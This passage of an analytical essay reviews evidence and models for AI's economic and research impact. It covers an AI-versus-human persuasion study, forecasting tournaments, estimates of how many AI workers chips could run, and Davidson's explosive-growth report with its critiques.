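|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | The tournament itself | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
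| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Every human persuader had a smaller estimated effect than the AI average.

The AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable factual claims, down from 37. Across all groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the change in opinion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

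In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per participant and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results do not refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because the experiments met only some of its conditions. The debaters and canvassers were trained, but each worked alone. They had no automated tools during the conversation, and the software stopped them from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. The first three experiments measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. A donation does cost something, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus, because people often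 give to charity voluntarily.

The study does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If humans were already near the limit of what persuasion can do, the AI should not have changed opinions by about 50% more than elite debaters did. The study also gives an example outside chess where speed matters a great deal. Nobody outside an experiment will make the AI type slowly, so this advantage matters even if a defender of the prediction calls slow typing a minor human weakness, like limited patience.

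The condition about self-interest is also stricter than the gorilla argument requires. Politicians and lobbyists gain power mostly by changing what people think is in their interest, and they rarely need anyone to act against that interest. The effects of persuasion faded, which is a better reason to doubt that persuasion leads to power. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might build up larger effects, but the experiments did not test that. The participants were also paid to sit through a long exchange, whereas an AI trying to persuade voters or officials would first have to get their attention.

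### The forecasting test

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs the competition that comes closest to the team condition. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen from the best on the site, with a team of the ten best AI bots. The score depends on how much probability each side gave to what happened, and zero means a tie. On a yes-or-no question, a deficit of 20 points means giving the true outcome about 18% less probability than the other side did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots trailed by 9 to 20 points per question in four rounds from 2024 to mid-2025. They trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

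Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Using a larger group of bots did not help either, since the combined forecast of all 274 was about 12 points behind the professionals. Averaging forecasts is a crude kind of cooperation, but the result shows that adding more AI systems to a group does not by itself make the group more capable.

The human team may also have used AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, notes that professional forecasters use language models too. It cites an experiment in which an assistant based on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. If the professionals relied on such tools, AI tied with people using AI, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. The questions fit their prediction less well. *FutureEval Spring Results* lists typical ones, such as how many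 vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

AI systems have done better in contests between individual entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. But a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, does not think recent tournament results prove that AI equals the best human forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he compares those results to exhibition matches.

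The other main evidence is ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the same people would do on newer questions, and it warns that this estimate gets less reliable with time.

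Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. It adds that some questions were about football or the weather, and that the AI systems may be copying the betting-market prices they can see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) gives some support to the last complaint. None of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market price they were shown, so this part of the test is weak evidence of independent judgement on either side.

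Narayanan and Kapoor use elections as an example, but the evidence on elections is thin. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average error scores (lower is better) across 16 races of 0.086 for the company's forecasters and 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket. An AI that copied the market would have scored worse than the forecasters. But the company did not score any AI, and forecasting errors across 16 races on one night could easily be correlated. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts of American political events from three AI companies alongside experts' forecasts, but gives no accuracy scores.

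Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since AI has matched trained teams but not clearly beaten them. Their theory implies that the bots should stop improving at about this level because the remaining error is due to chance. The near-zero gap in two rounds fits that, but it would also fit a steady improvement that continues past the human level. If the bots take a clear lead in later rounds, the claim that humans were already near the limit will be wrong for forecasting.

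Even AI systems with a clear lead on tournament questions could lack much of what strategic planning requires. A planner has to compare what would happen after different actions, whereas most tournament questions are only about what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year before the post, in which AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

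## The argument from workers that can be copied

AI could transform society even if it only matched skilled workers, because it would have advantages they lack. Training each engineer takes more than twenty years, while a developer can train an AI model once and then copy it within minutes. The copies can work on thousands of problems at once, faster than people if the hardware allows, and for all 168 hours of the week instead of about 40.

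The supply of skilled work would then depend on the supply of computer chips, which grows far faster than the supply of educated people. This argument requires only a machine that does the job for less than a human, while Good's argument and the argument from human dominance require one that outperforms humans.

### Emulated brains and duplicated people

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the consequences of copyable workers in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). His workers are "ems", emulations of particular people's brains that can do any desk work those people could do. He expected ems to arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. But most of his economics would apply to any software that can replace a worker.

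Employers would copy the most productive people, so Hanson expects most ems to descend from fewer than a thousand humans. Making another copy would be profitable as long as an em earned more than it cost to run, so competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of hardware and energy. Humans could no longer live on wages and would need investments. The economy would lose its main limit on growth, because output could buy more workers, who would produce more output. Hanson estimates that the economy would double about once a month. He bases this partly on how much growth sped up when people moved from foraging to farming and from farming to industry, but two past cases are weak evidence about a third. He also expects the typical em to think about a thousand times faster than a human, so it would do a year of thinking in about nine hours.

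In *The Duplicator* (2021), Karnofsky makes the same argument without computers. He borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who steps into it, including their skills and memories. In his toy economy, 100 people produce 100 units of resources and five ideas a year, and every 10 units are enough to make one more copy. Suppose that each idea raises output per person by 1% of its starting level, and that the number of ideas grows in proportion to the population. In the second year, 110 people each produce 1.05 units, so output has grown by 15.5%. Between the nineteenth and twentieth years, it grows by 87%.

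Without the machine, the same 100 people would keep having five ideas a year, and growth would fall from 5% to about 2.6% over the same period, so the acceleration comes entirely from copying. But the toy economy never runs out of land or materials and its ideas never get harder to find, so its growth rates are not a forecast. In a sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky adds that software people could run faster than humans when work was urgent and more slowly when money was short.

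Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied the idea to AI models in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The "powerful AI" he describes is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, well above the skilled worker that the basic argument needs. It can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer, including operating laboratory equipment. Amodei expected the chips that trained such a model to be able to run millions of copies of it, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with each copy working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

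### How many copies the chips could run

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) gives a way to check the claim about millions of copies. It compares how much text OpenAI's chips can process in a day with how much a person's work requires, measuring both in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
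| Chips that run models | 44% of OpenAI's estimated 1.1 million | 480,000 (in units of Nvidia's H100 chip) |
| Computation per day | 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, at about 12% of full use | 10²⁵ operations |
| Tokens per day | 100 to 600 billion operations for each token | 10 to 100 trillion |
| Tokens per day, adjusted for ChatGPT's actual traffic | About 4 billion messages a day, plus business customers | 19 trillion |
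| Equivalent workers | 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day | 2.4 to 24 million |

The last assumption is based on software tasks that take a person an hour, for which GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens. Epoch also made an estimate from the speed of human thought. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so the same chips could do the work of 80 million people. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method divides the chips' computing power by a guess at the brain's (10¹⁵ operations a second) and gives only about 100,000 workers.

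These AI workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with them in 2025. But they did those tasks more cheaply than people. An hour of debugging, for example, cost $50 to $100 from an engineer and $1 to $10 from GPT-5.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a similar estimate for top researchers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They assume that OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens a day and that a day of a researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens, the average that models used in test runs of up to eight hours on AI research problems. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they conclude that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

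The figure depends on expert-level AI needing no more computing power than today's models, which nobody can check until such AI exists. The models in those tests were not doing the work of top researchers, and a system that could do that work might have to use many more tokens. If a day of first-rate research took 50 million tokens, ten times the most that Chan and colleagues allow for, the AI workforce would shrink to 200,000. Even that would be a very large increase, since leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

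A developer also has other uses for its chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that a cluster running millions of copies cannot train the next model at the same time. This matters most if the copies are supposed to produce better AI and less if they work on medicine, although paying customers would still compete for the same hardware.

A million copies also would not necessarily achieve a million times as much as one. Philip Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that progress may depend on how well people can divide research among virtual researchers, coordinate them and combine their results. Copies of a single model are also likely to share its blind spots, so a large group may do no better than a small one, as with the Metaculus bots.

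### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, are less interested in the number of copies at any moment than in how fast it grows. Their estimate of that growth has five steps:

1. The computing power used for the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year.
2. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. Multiplying 4.5 by 3 gives 13.5, which they round down to a tenfold yearly gain in "effective" training compute.
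3. They assume that developers use the whole gain to make models of the same ability cheaper to run, so a given chip can run ten times as many copies each year. Prices support this. Using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and about $0.04 less than three years later.
4. The stock of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold a year. The number of copies therefore grows 25-fold.
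5. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times as fast.

A quantity that starts small enough can grow 25-fold a year and still be negligible for some time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore focus on the decade after AI reaches parity, the point at which AI systems contribute as much research effort as all human researchers. Their conservative scenario also assumes much slower growth in that decade. Training runs stop growing, while each year algorithms improve 2.5-fold and the stock of chips doubles. Together these make AI research effort grow fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade.

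To find out how much they need, they use a standard formula from economics:

growth rate of technology = *α* × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent 2.4 means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology's growth rate settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. At that rate, technology improves about 3.5-fold in a century.

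Achieving the same improvement in ten years takes growth ten times as fast. Effort would first have to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is ten. It would then have to grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade, to keep up with the rising difficulty. The total increase is roughly 620-fold. In the conservative scenario, effort increases ten million-fold, which in this model is enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

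Developments since 2025 broadly support the inputs. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report an Epoch AI forecast that the number of AI chips in the world, now about 20 million, will double about every nine months, or grow 2.5-fold a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

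The third step is less secure. The price declines are for models that match an older model on some test, and a cheap model that equals GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice exam may not match it on other tasks. Even so, the conclusion would still hold if the yearly growth factor were overestimated by a few times. If effort grew twofold a year instead of fivefold, it would still rise about a thousandfold in a decade. The larger uncertainty is whether more thinking would produce more technology at the rate the formula assumes.

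### Research that waits on experiments

Much of science consists of growing cells, making materials and following patients. Amodei thinks economists should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more gets done when extra intelligence is available and everything else stays the same. He lists five things that hold those returns down:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments cannot start until the previous one has finished.
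- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and cleverer physicists would have the same measurements.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, and even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits all slow things down.
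- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a computation needs some minimum of energy.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal tests. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expects a tenfold speed-up rather than a thousandfold one because of these limits. He expects as much as tenfold because a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, produced much of biology's progress, and a few exceptional people made many of them. Amodei trained as a biophysicist, so he knows the field, but he also runs a company that sells AI.

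MacAskill and Moorhouse arrive at a similar speed-up and reply to the objection. They accept that drug development and high-energy physics would speed up least, but argue that the average pace of progress across all fields could still rise tenfold if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects moved fast enough. AI researchers could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the rest. People could move into laboratory work under AI direction until robots took over.

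To quantify the physical limits, they treat research as 70% thinking and 30% physical work and equipment. A century of progress in a decade then takes about 10,000 times as much thinking, far less than the conservative scenario supplies. However, their formula lets thinking make up for missing equipment without limit, so ten million times as much thinking has the effect of 80,000 times as much research, even if laboratories get no extra equipment. If experiments and thinking had to grow together, the extra thinking would achieve very little once laboratories were at capacity.

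MacAskill and Moorhouse partly concede this in a footnote. They try a different formula, in which each additional researcher has less work that can usefully be done in parallel. The same ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress about 13-fold, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that after accounting for this, the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear.

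Copying AI workers increases the number of projects that can run at once, but it does not shorten any of them. A million AI researchers could design a thousand clinical trials, but a trial that has to follow its patients for five years would still take five years. A field with many independent questions would benefit greatly, provided it could find enough patients and doctors. In a field where each answer determines the next question, ten such trials would have to run one after another, which would take fifty years. Nobody has measured well how much of science has to proceed in sequence like this.

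### Mathematics and biology in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so the effect of copying should appear there early. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, an article in The Next Web, the results include a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of objects and a new result about the Riemann zeta function. The Hodge conjecture is a famous problem in geometry, and the zeta function describes how prime numbers are spread out.

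OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, and then decide whether the result is interesting. They had barely begun a day after the release. The volume fits the copying argument well, since human researchers rarely produce hundreds of papers at a time. But it also creates a backlog for the people who check the work, so a human constraint of the kind Amodei lists applies even in a subject without experiments.

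The evidence from biology is harder to interpret. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that determining these structures by experiment would in some sense have taken millions of researcher-years. But AlphaFold's success depended on about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory over half a century, and many fields have no comparable data.

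In September 2026, Anthropic said that its general-purpose model, Claude, had helped make a biological discovery (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times ran the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, and a research group in Copenhagen told the newspaper that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the case provides little evidence about whether AI can make such discoveries without people in a laboratory. Claude may still have sped up the last stage by interpreting existing data, which is one of the ways MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help experimental science.

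### Copies that do ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, doubt that automating research will be the main source of AI's economic value. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research accounts for less of economic growth than people tend to assume. Workers also become more productive when they have more and better equipment and when firms learn from experience. Researchers need a wide range of skills, including working with their hands and coordinating with colleagues. AI that could replace them entirely could probably replace most other workers too, so it would already have taken over a large part of the economy.

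Erdil and Barnett do expect a transformation, but they disagree with Amodei, and with MacAskill and Moorhouse, about how it would come. If they are right, most of the change would come from AI spreading through millions of ordinary jobs in full view of the public, and only a small part from AI scientists in a data centre. Slow experiments would then matter less, because a company can put more copies to work on its accounts without new discoveries. Their version is closer to Hanson's and to *The Duplicator*, in which the copies do every sort of work.

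Broad automation would take far more copies than automating research. The world has roughly ten million researchers, so Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would expand that workforce by about 70% if they could do the job. They would add only about 0.2% to the global workforce of more than three billion. A developer with limited hardware could therefore change research long before it changed employment, even if broad automation is eventually worth more.

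That gap may close quickly for desk work. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. Those agents could work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States, although delays in building data centres could slow this. For cleaning, nursing and construction, AI would also need robots. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* (2026) that software can spread almost instantly, while factories have to build every robot from physical components. Even if robots became as capable as human workers overnight, production would take time to catch up.

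## Davidson's 2021 report on explosive economic growth

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines how growth would change if the economy could use part of each year's output to add AI workers. Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, partly to check Ajeya Cotra's forecast of an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Cotra's threshold for "transformative" was growth of 20 to 30% a year, so strong economic reasons to expect about 3% a year until 2100 would have refuted her forecast.

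Davidson found no such reasons, because the two longest records of growth support different forecasts. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and extending that trend implies no explosive growth. But the growth rate of total world output has risen over 10,000 years, and extending that trend leads to growth of 30% a year within a few decades. Davidson gives the American record more weight for the near future because its data are better, and gives the long record more weight the further ahead he looks. To choose between the two forecasts, he needed to know why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating.

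### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Ten thousand years ago, the world economy took roughly 3,000 years to double. The growth rate needed thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted one equation to the whole period, from an output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on about $400 a year) to $74 trillion in 2019. Without its random element, the equation is:

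growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*

*Y* is world output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes. If *B* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster, and output in the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. In his fitted equation, output reaches infinity around 2047.

Nobody takes that date literally. The 1960 population model that Thorstad cites predicted an infinite population in November 2026, but by 2020 population growth had fallen to half its 1968 peak. The important questions are why such an equation fits the past and what changed.

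Davidson largely accepts an explanation that the economist Michael Kremer offered in 1993. More people have more ideas, such as better ways to farm. Better farming feeds more people, who then have more ideas. In Davidson's illustration, every hundred ideas allow the population to double. A small population takes 3,000 years to produce the first hundred, the larger population takes 1,000 years to produce the next hundred, and the one after that takes 300. Living standards barely improve, because the extra food feeds extra people.

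From about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children as they became wealthier. New ideas then made people richer without increasing the population, which broke the loop. If the loop had driven the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and growth in output per person in the leading economies has in fact been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that could do research and run businesses would restore the loop, because wealth from new ideas would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas.

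Kremer also compared five regions that had developed in isolation. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The chance of two rankings of five matching by luck is 1 in 120. But regions with more people also tended to have more land and more species to domesticate, so population may not have caused the differences in technology.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objects that the ancient data are too poor to distinguish a steady acceleration from a few separate jumps. Before 1800, most people lived near subsistence, so world output mostly tracked population, and few ancient societies held censuses. One population series is widely used, but its compilers wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rose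 roughly in line with the size of the economy, but its ancient estimates have the same weakness.

Hanson (2000) gives the simplest version of the alternative, dividing history into foraging, farming and industrial eras, each with its own constant growth rate. Garfinkel thinks a messier version is more likely, in which growth within each era followed no simple rule but stayed below a rough ceiling.

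Roodman's own test is evidence for a jump in the nineteenth century. He fitted his equation to the data up to 1700 and simulated later output. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier dates to the data. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but denies that this makes another acceleration less likely. Hanson assumed separate jumps and still concluded that the next one might bring an economy that doubles in days or weeks.

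Separate jumps weaken Davidson's argument in one respect. Some economists explain the industrial revolution by a one-time shift from farming, which needs a lot of land, to industry, which needs little. That explanation gives no reason to expect another jump from AI. Davidson accepts that such structural changes happened but thinks the loop mattered too. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky, who relied on the same loop in *The Duplicator*, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit. On this evidence, history gives a reason not to rule out explosive growth, but little reason to expect it.

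### Jones's equation for ideas

Davidson's theoretical argument doesn't need the ancient data, because it starts from models that economists built to explain steady modern growth. Many of them use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of technology = *δ* × *L*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology (the stock of useful ideas) and *δ* is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse used this equation, with *λ* at 0.75 and *β* at 2.4, in their argument that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

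The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers would make technology grow twice as fast. If it is below 1, the extra researchers help less than that, because some duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The exponent *β* measures how much harder it becomes to keep up the same percentage growth as technology advances. Old ideas can help researchers find new ones, as calculus helped physicists, but researchers also find the easiest ideas first. *β* is zero if these two effects together let a fixed number of researchers keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If *β* is positive, growth slows unless the number of researchers rises.

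For technology to grow at a constant rate, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom, so *λ* times the growth rate of researchers must equal *β* times the growth rate of technology. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate *λ* ÷ *β* at about one third for the American economy, so if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by about 1%. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only for a while, since it cannot exceed the whole workforce. In the long run, technological growth therefore depends on population growth, and it fades if the population stops growing. Davidson gives a chance of at least 25%, with a central estimate of about 40%, that growth will have slowed by 2100, with the world economy doubling only every 50 years or so.

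### When labour becomes an accumulable input

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, and each produces 0.4 units of output a year. People reinvest a quarter of the 40 units of output, which adds 10 machines, so the stock of machines grows by 10%. It can't keep growing this fast if the number of human workers is fixed. If machines account for a third of output, roughly their share today, doubling them raises output by only 26%. Each machine then produces about 0.25 units instead of 0.4, and growth in the stock falls to 6.3%. Growth keeps falling unless technology improves.

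If the machines include AI and robots that can do all the work, doubling them doubles the workforce too. Each unit still yields 0.4, so the stock grows by 0.25 × 0.4 = 10% every year, with no new technology and no extra people. Once technology has doubled, each unit yields 0.8 and the stock grows by 20% a year, rising to 30% once technology has tripled.

The machines can also do research, so their number replaces *L* in Jones's equation. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents, and technology growing by 2.2% a year at the start, technology doubles after about 23 years and reaches three times its starting level less than eight years later. Ideas get harder to find throughout, but the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate. The equations give infinite output after 45 years, so they must fail before then.

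These figures leave out depreciation, which matters a lot for chips because firms replace them every few years. If a tenth of the stock wore out each year, growth in the 10% case would be zero and growth in the 20% case would halve. The calculation also assumes that machines can do every task. If some tasks still need people, those tasks may limit growth.

Davidson concluded from these considerations that AI has at least a 10% chance of driving explosive growth by 2100. This is roughly the product of a more than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early enough and a more than one-third chance that growth then reaches 30%. His central estimate was about 25%, which he called unstable.

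Besides an unforeseen bottleneck, Davidson worried that societies might choose to grow slowly, that ideas might become much harder to find, or that technology might approach its physical limits before growth became explosive. He also gave 10 to 20% weight to theories in which investment in equipment and skills, rather than new ideas, drove past growth. Only some of those theories imply that AI would cause explosive growth.

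Economists in the most thorough survey Davidson could find expected much slower growth. Their average forecast for growth per person until 2100 was 2.1% a year, and all were at least 90% confident that it would stay below 5%. But the survey showed them growth data only from 1900 onwards and didn't mention advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

### Benjamin Jones's review

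Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the equation) reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*. He praised the report's clarity but thought 30% growth "very unlikely".

Davidson argued that since growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again, to 30%. Benjamin Jones replied that the ratio depends on an ancient growth rate that nobody knows. If growth was once zero, the ratio is infinite. The only reliable historical finding is that growth rose by about three percentage points, far less than the rise of almost thirty that Davidson was considering. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. That is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30% because it sounds absurd, but it doesn't make 30% likely.

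Benjamin Jones also said that such growth would raise income per person about 700-fold in 25 years, whereas Americans today have only about 100 times the income a person needs to survive. He said the economy would have to replace most of its equipment repeatedly, and that the owners of the old equipment and the workers trained to use it would resist.

Davidson replied that much of the growth could come from spreading existing living standards. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, while some people consume more than $1 million. Bringing everyone up to that level in 18 years would take growth of about 30% a year and little new technology. Benjamin Jones objected that poor countries already fail to adopt existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that Davidson hadn't shown how AI would solve those problems. Davidson pointed out that skilled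 people who move to poor countries still earn high salaries there, which suggests that a shortage of skills is part of the problem. If other regions resisted full automation, a single region that allowed it could outgrow them until they copied it or it made up most of the world economy.

Benjamin Jones's main objection is that tasks AI cannot do would limit growth, but he also doubts that full automation would be enough for explosive growth. Adding driverless cars to a city does not get anyone across town faster, and too many would cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires an invention, and inventions can require slow experiments. This argument is a problem for any model in which twice as many machines produce twice as much of everything.

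Davidson and Benjamin Jones ended up closer in their views than they had started. Jones found 30% annual growth more plausible if it lasted only about a decade, since a century of it would multiply income 250 billion times. Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. But even a decade of it would multiply output almost fourteenfold, a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

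### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which they revised in 2024, tried to put numbers on the objections. They count growth as explosive only when world output exceeds its previous peak by 30% within a year, so that a rebound after a disaster doesn't qualify. They give three arguments for expecting it once AI can replace human labour:

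- **New ideas and more workers reinforce each other.** This is Davidson's loop. With Bloom's estimate of how hard ideas are to find, growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling all machines and AI workers raises output by more than about 60%.
- **The AI workforce could grow fast even without new technology.** In their model, growth exceeds 30% if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that people invest. They estimate the cost at $15,000 from the price of chips and a guess at the brain's computing power, so investing 20% of output would be enough.
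- **Rapid automation could cause a one-off jump in output.** If output rose a hundredfold over 15 years, growth would average 36% a year. Over 50 years, it would average less than 10%.

The calculation for the AI workforce is the easiest to overturn. If matching a person takes ten times as much computing power, which is within the range of published estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest their entire output. The $150,000 also leaves out the cost of robots. But hardware prices have halved about every two and a half years. At that rate, a delay of a decade or two before such AI arrives would offset a tenfold error.

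Erdil and Besiroglu then judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Countries would gain enormously by breaking ranks; Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment will run short | Land and energy leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
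| Automation will be slow | The last tasks to go add the most output, so growth would come late but fast | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable or hard to control | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Official statistics will miss the growth | Agencies would adapt to so large a change | Unlikely |
| Research will prove harder than expected | More AI workers would raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
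| People will prefer human services | The preference would have to cover a large part of the economy | Very unlikely |
| Computers and electricity did not speed up growth | Neither could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits growth | The limits are too far away to matter this century | Very unlikely |

Even if each obstacle is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, it may be likely that at least one will. But that chance is smaller than it would be if the obstacles were independent, because they depend partly on how valuable intelligence is. If it were less valuable than assumed in the models, companies would automate more slowly and governments would give up less by restricting AI. If it were very valuable, AI would help people get around most of the obstacles.

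Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at about even. In their introduction they describe this as the chance that widespread automation and then explosive growth happen this century, but in their discussion they describe it as the chance of explosive growth if AGI arrives this century. Both can be right only if AGI this century is close to certain, and their arguments support only the conditional version. Davidson's comparable figure was a little over one third, so the two reviews are much closer than a comparison of his 10% with their 50% would imply.

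### Which kind of automation matters

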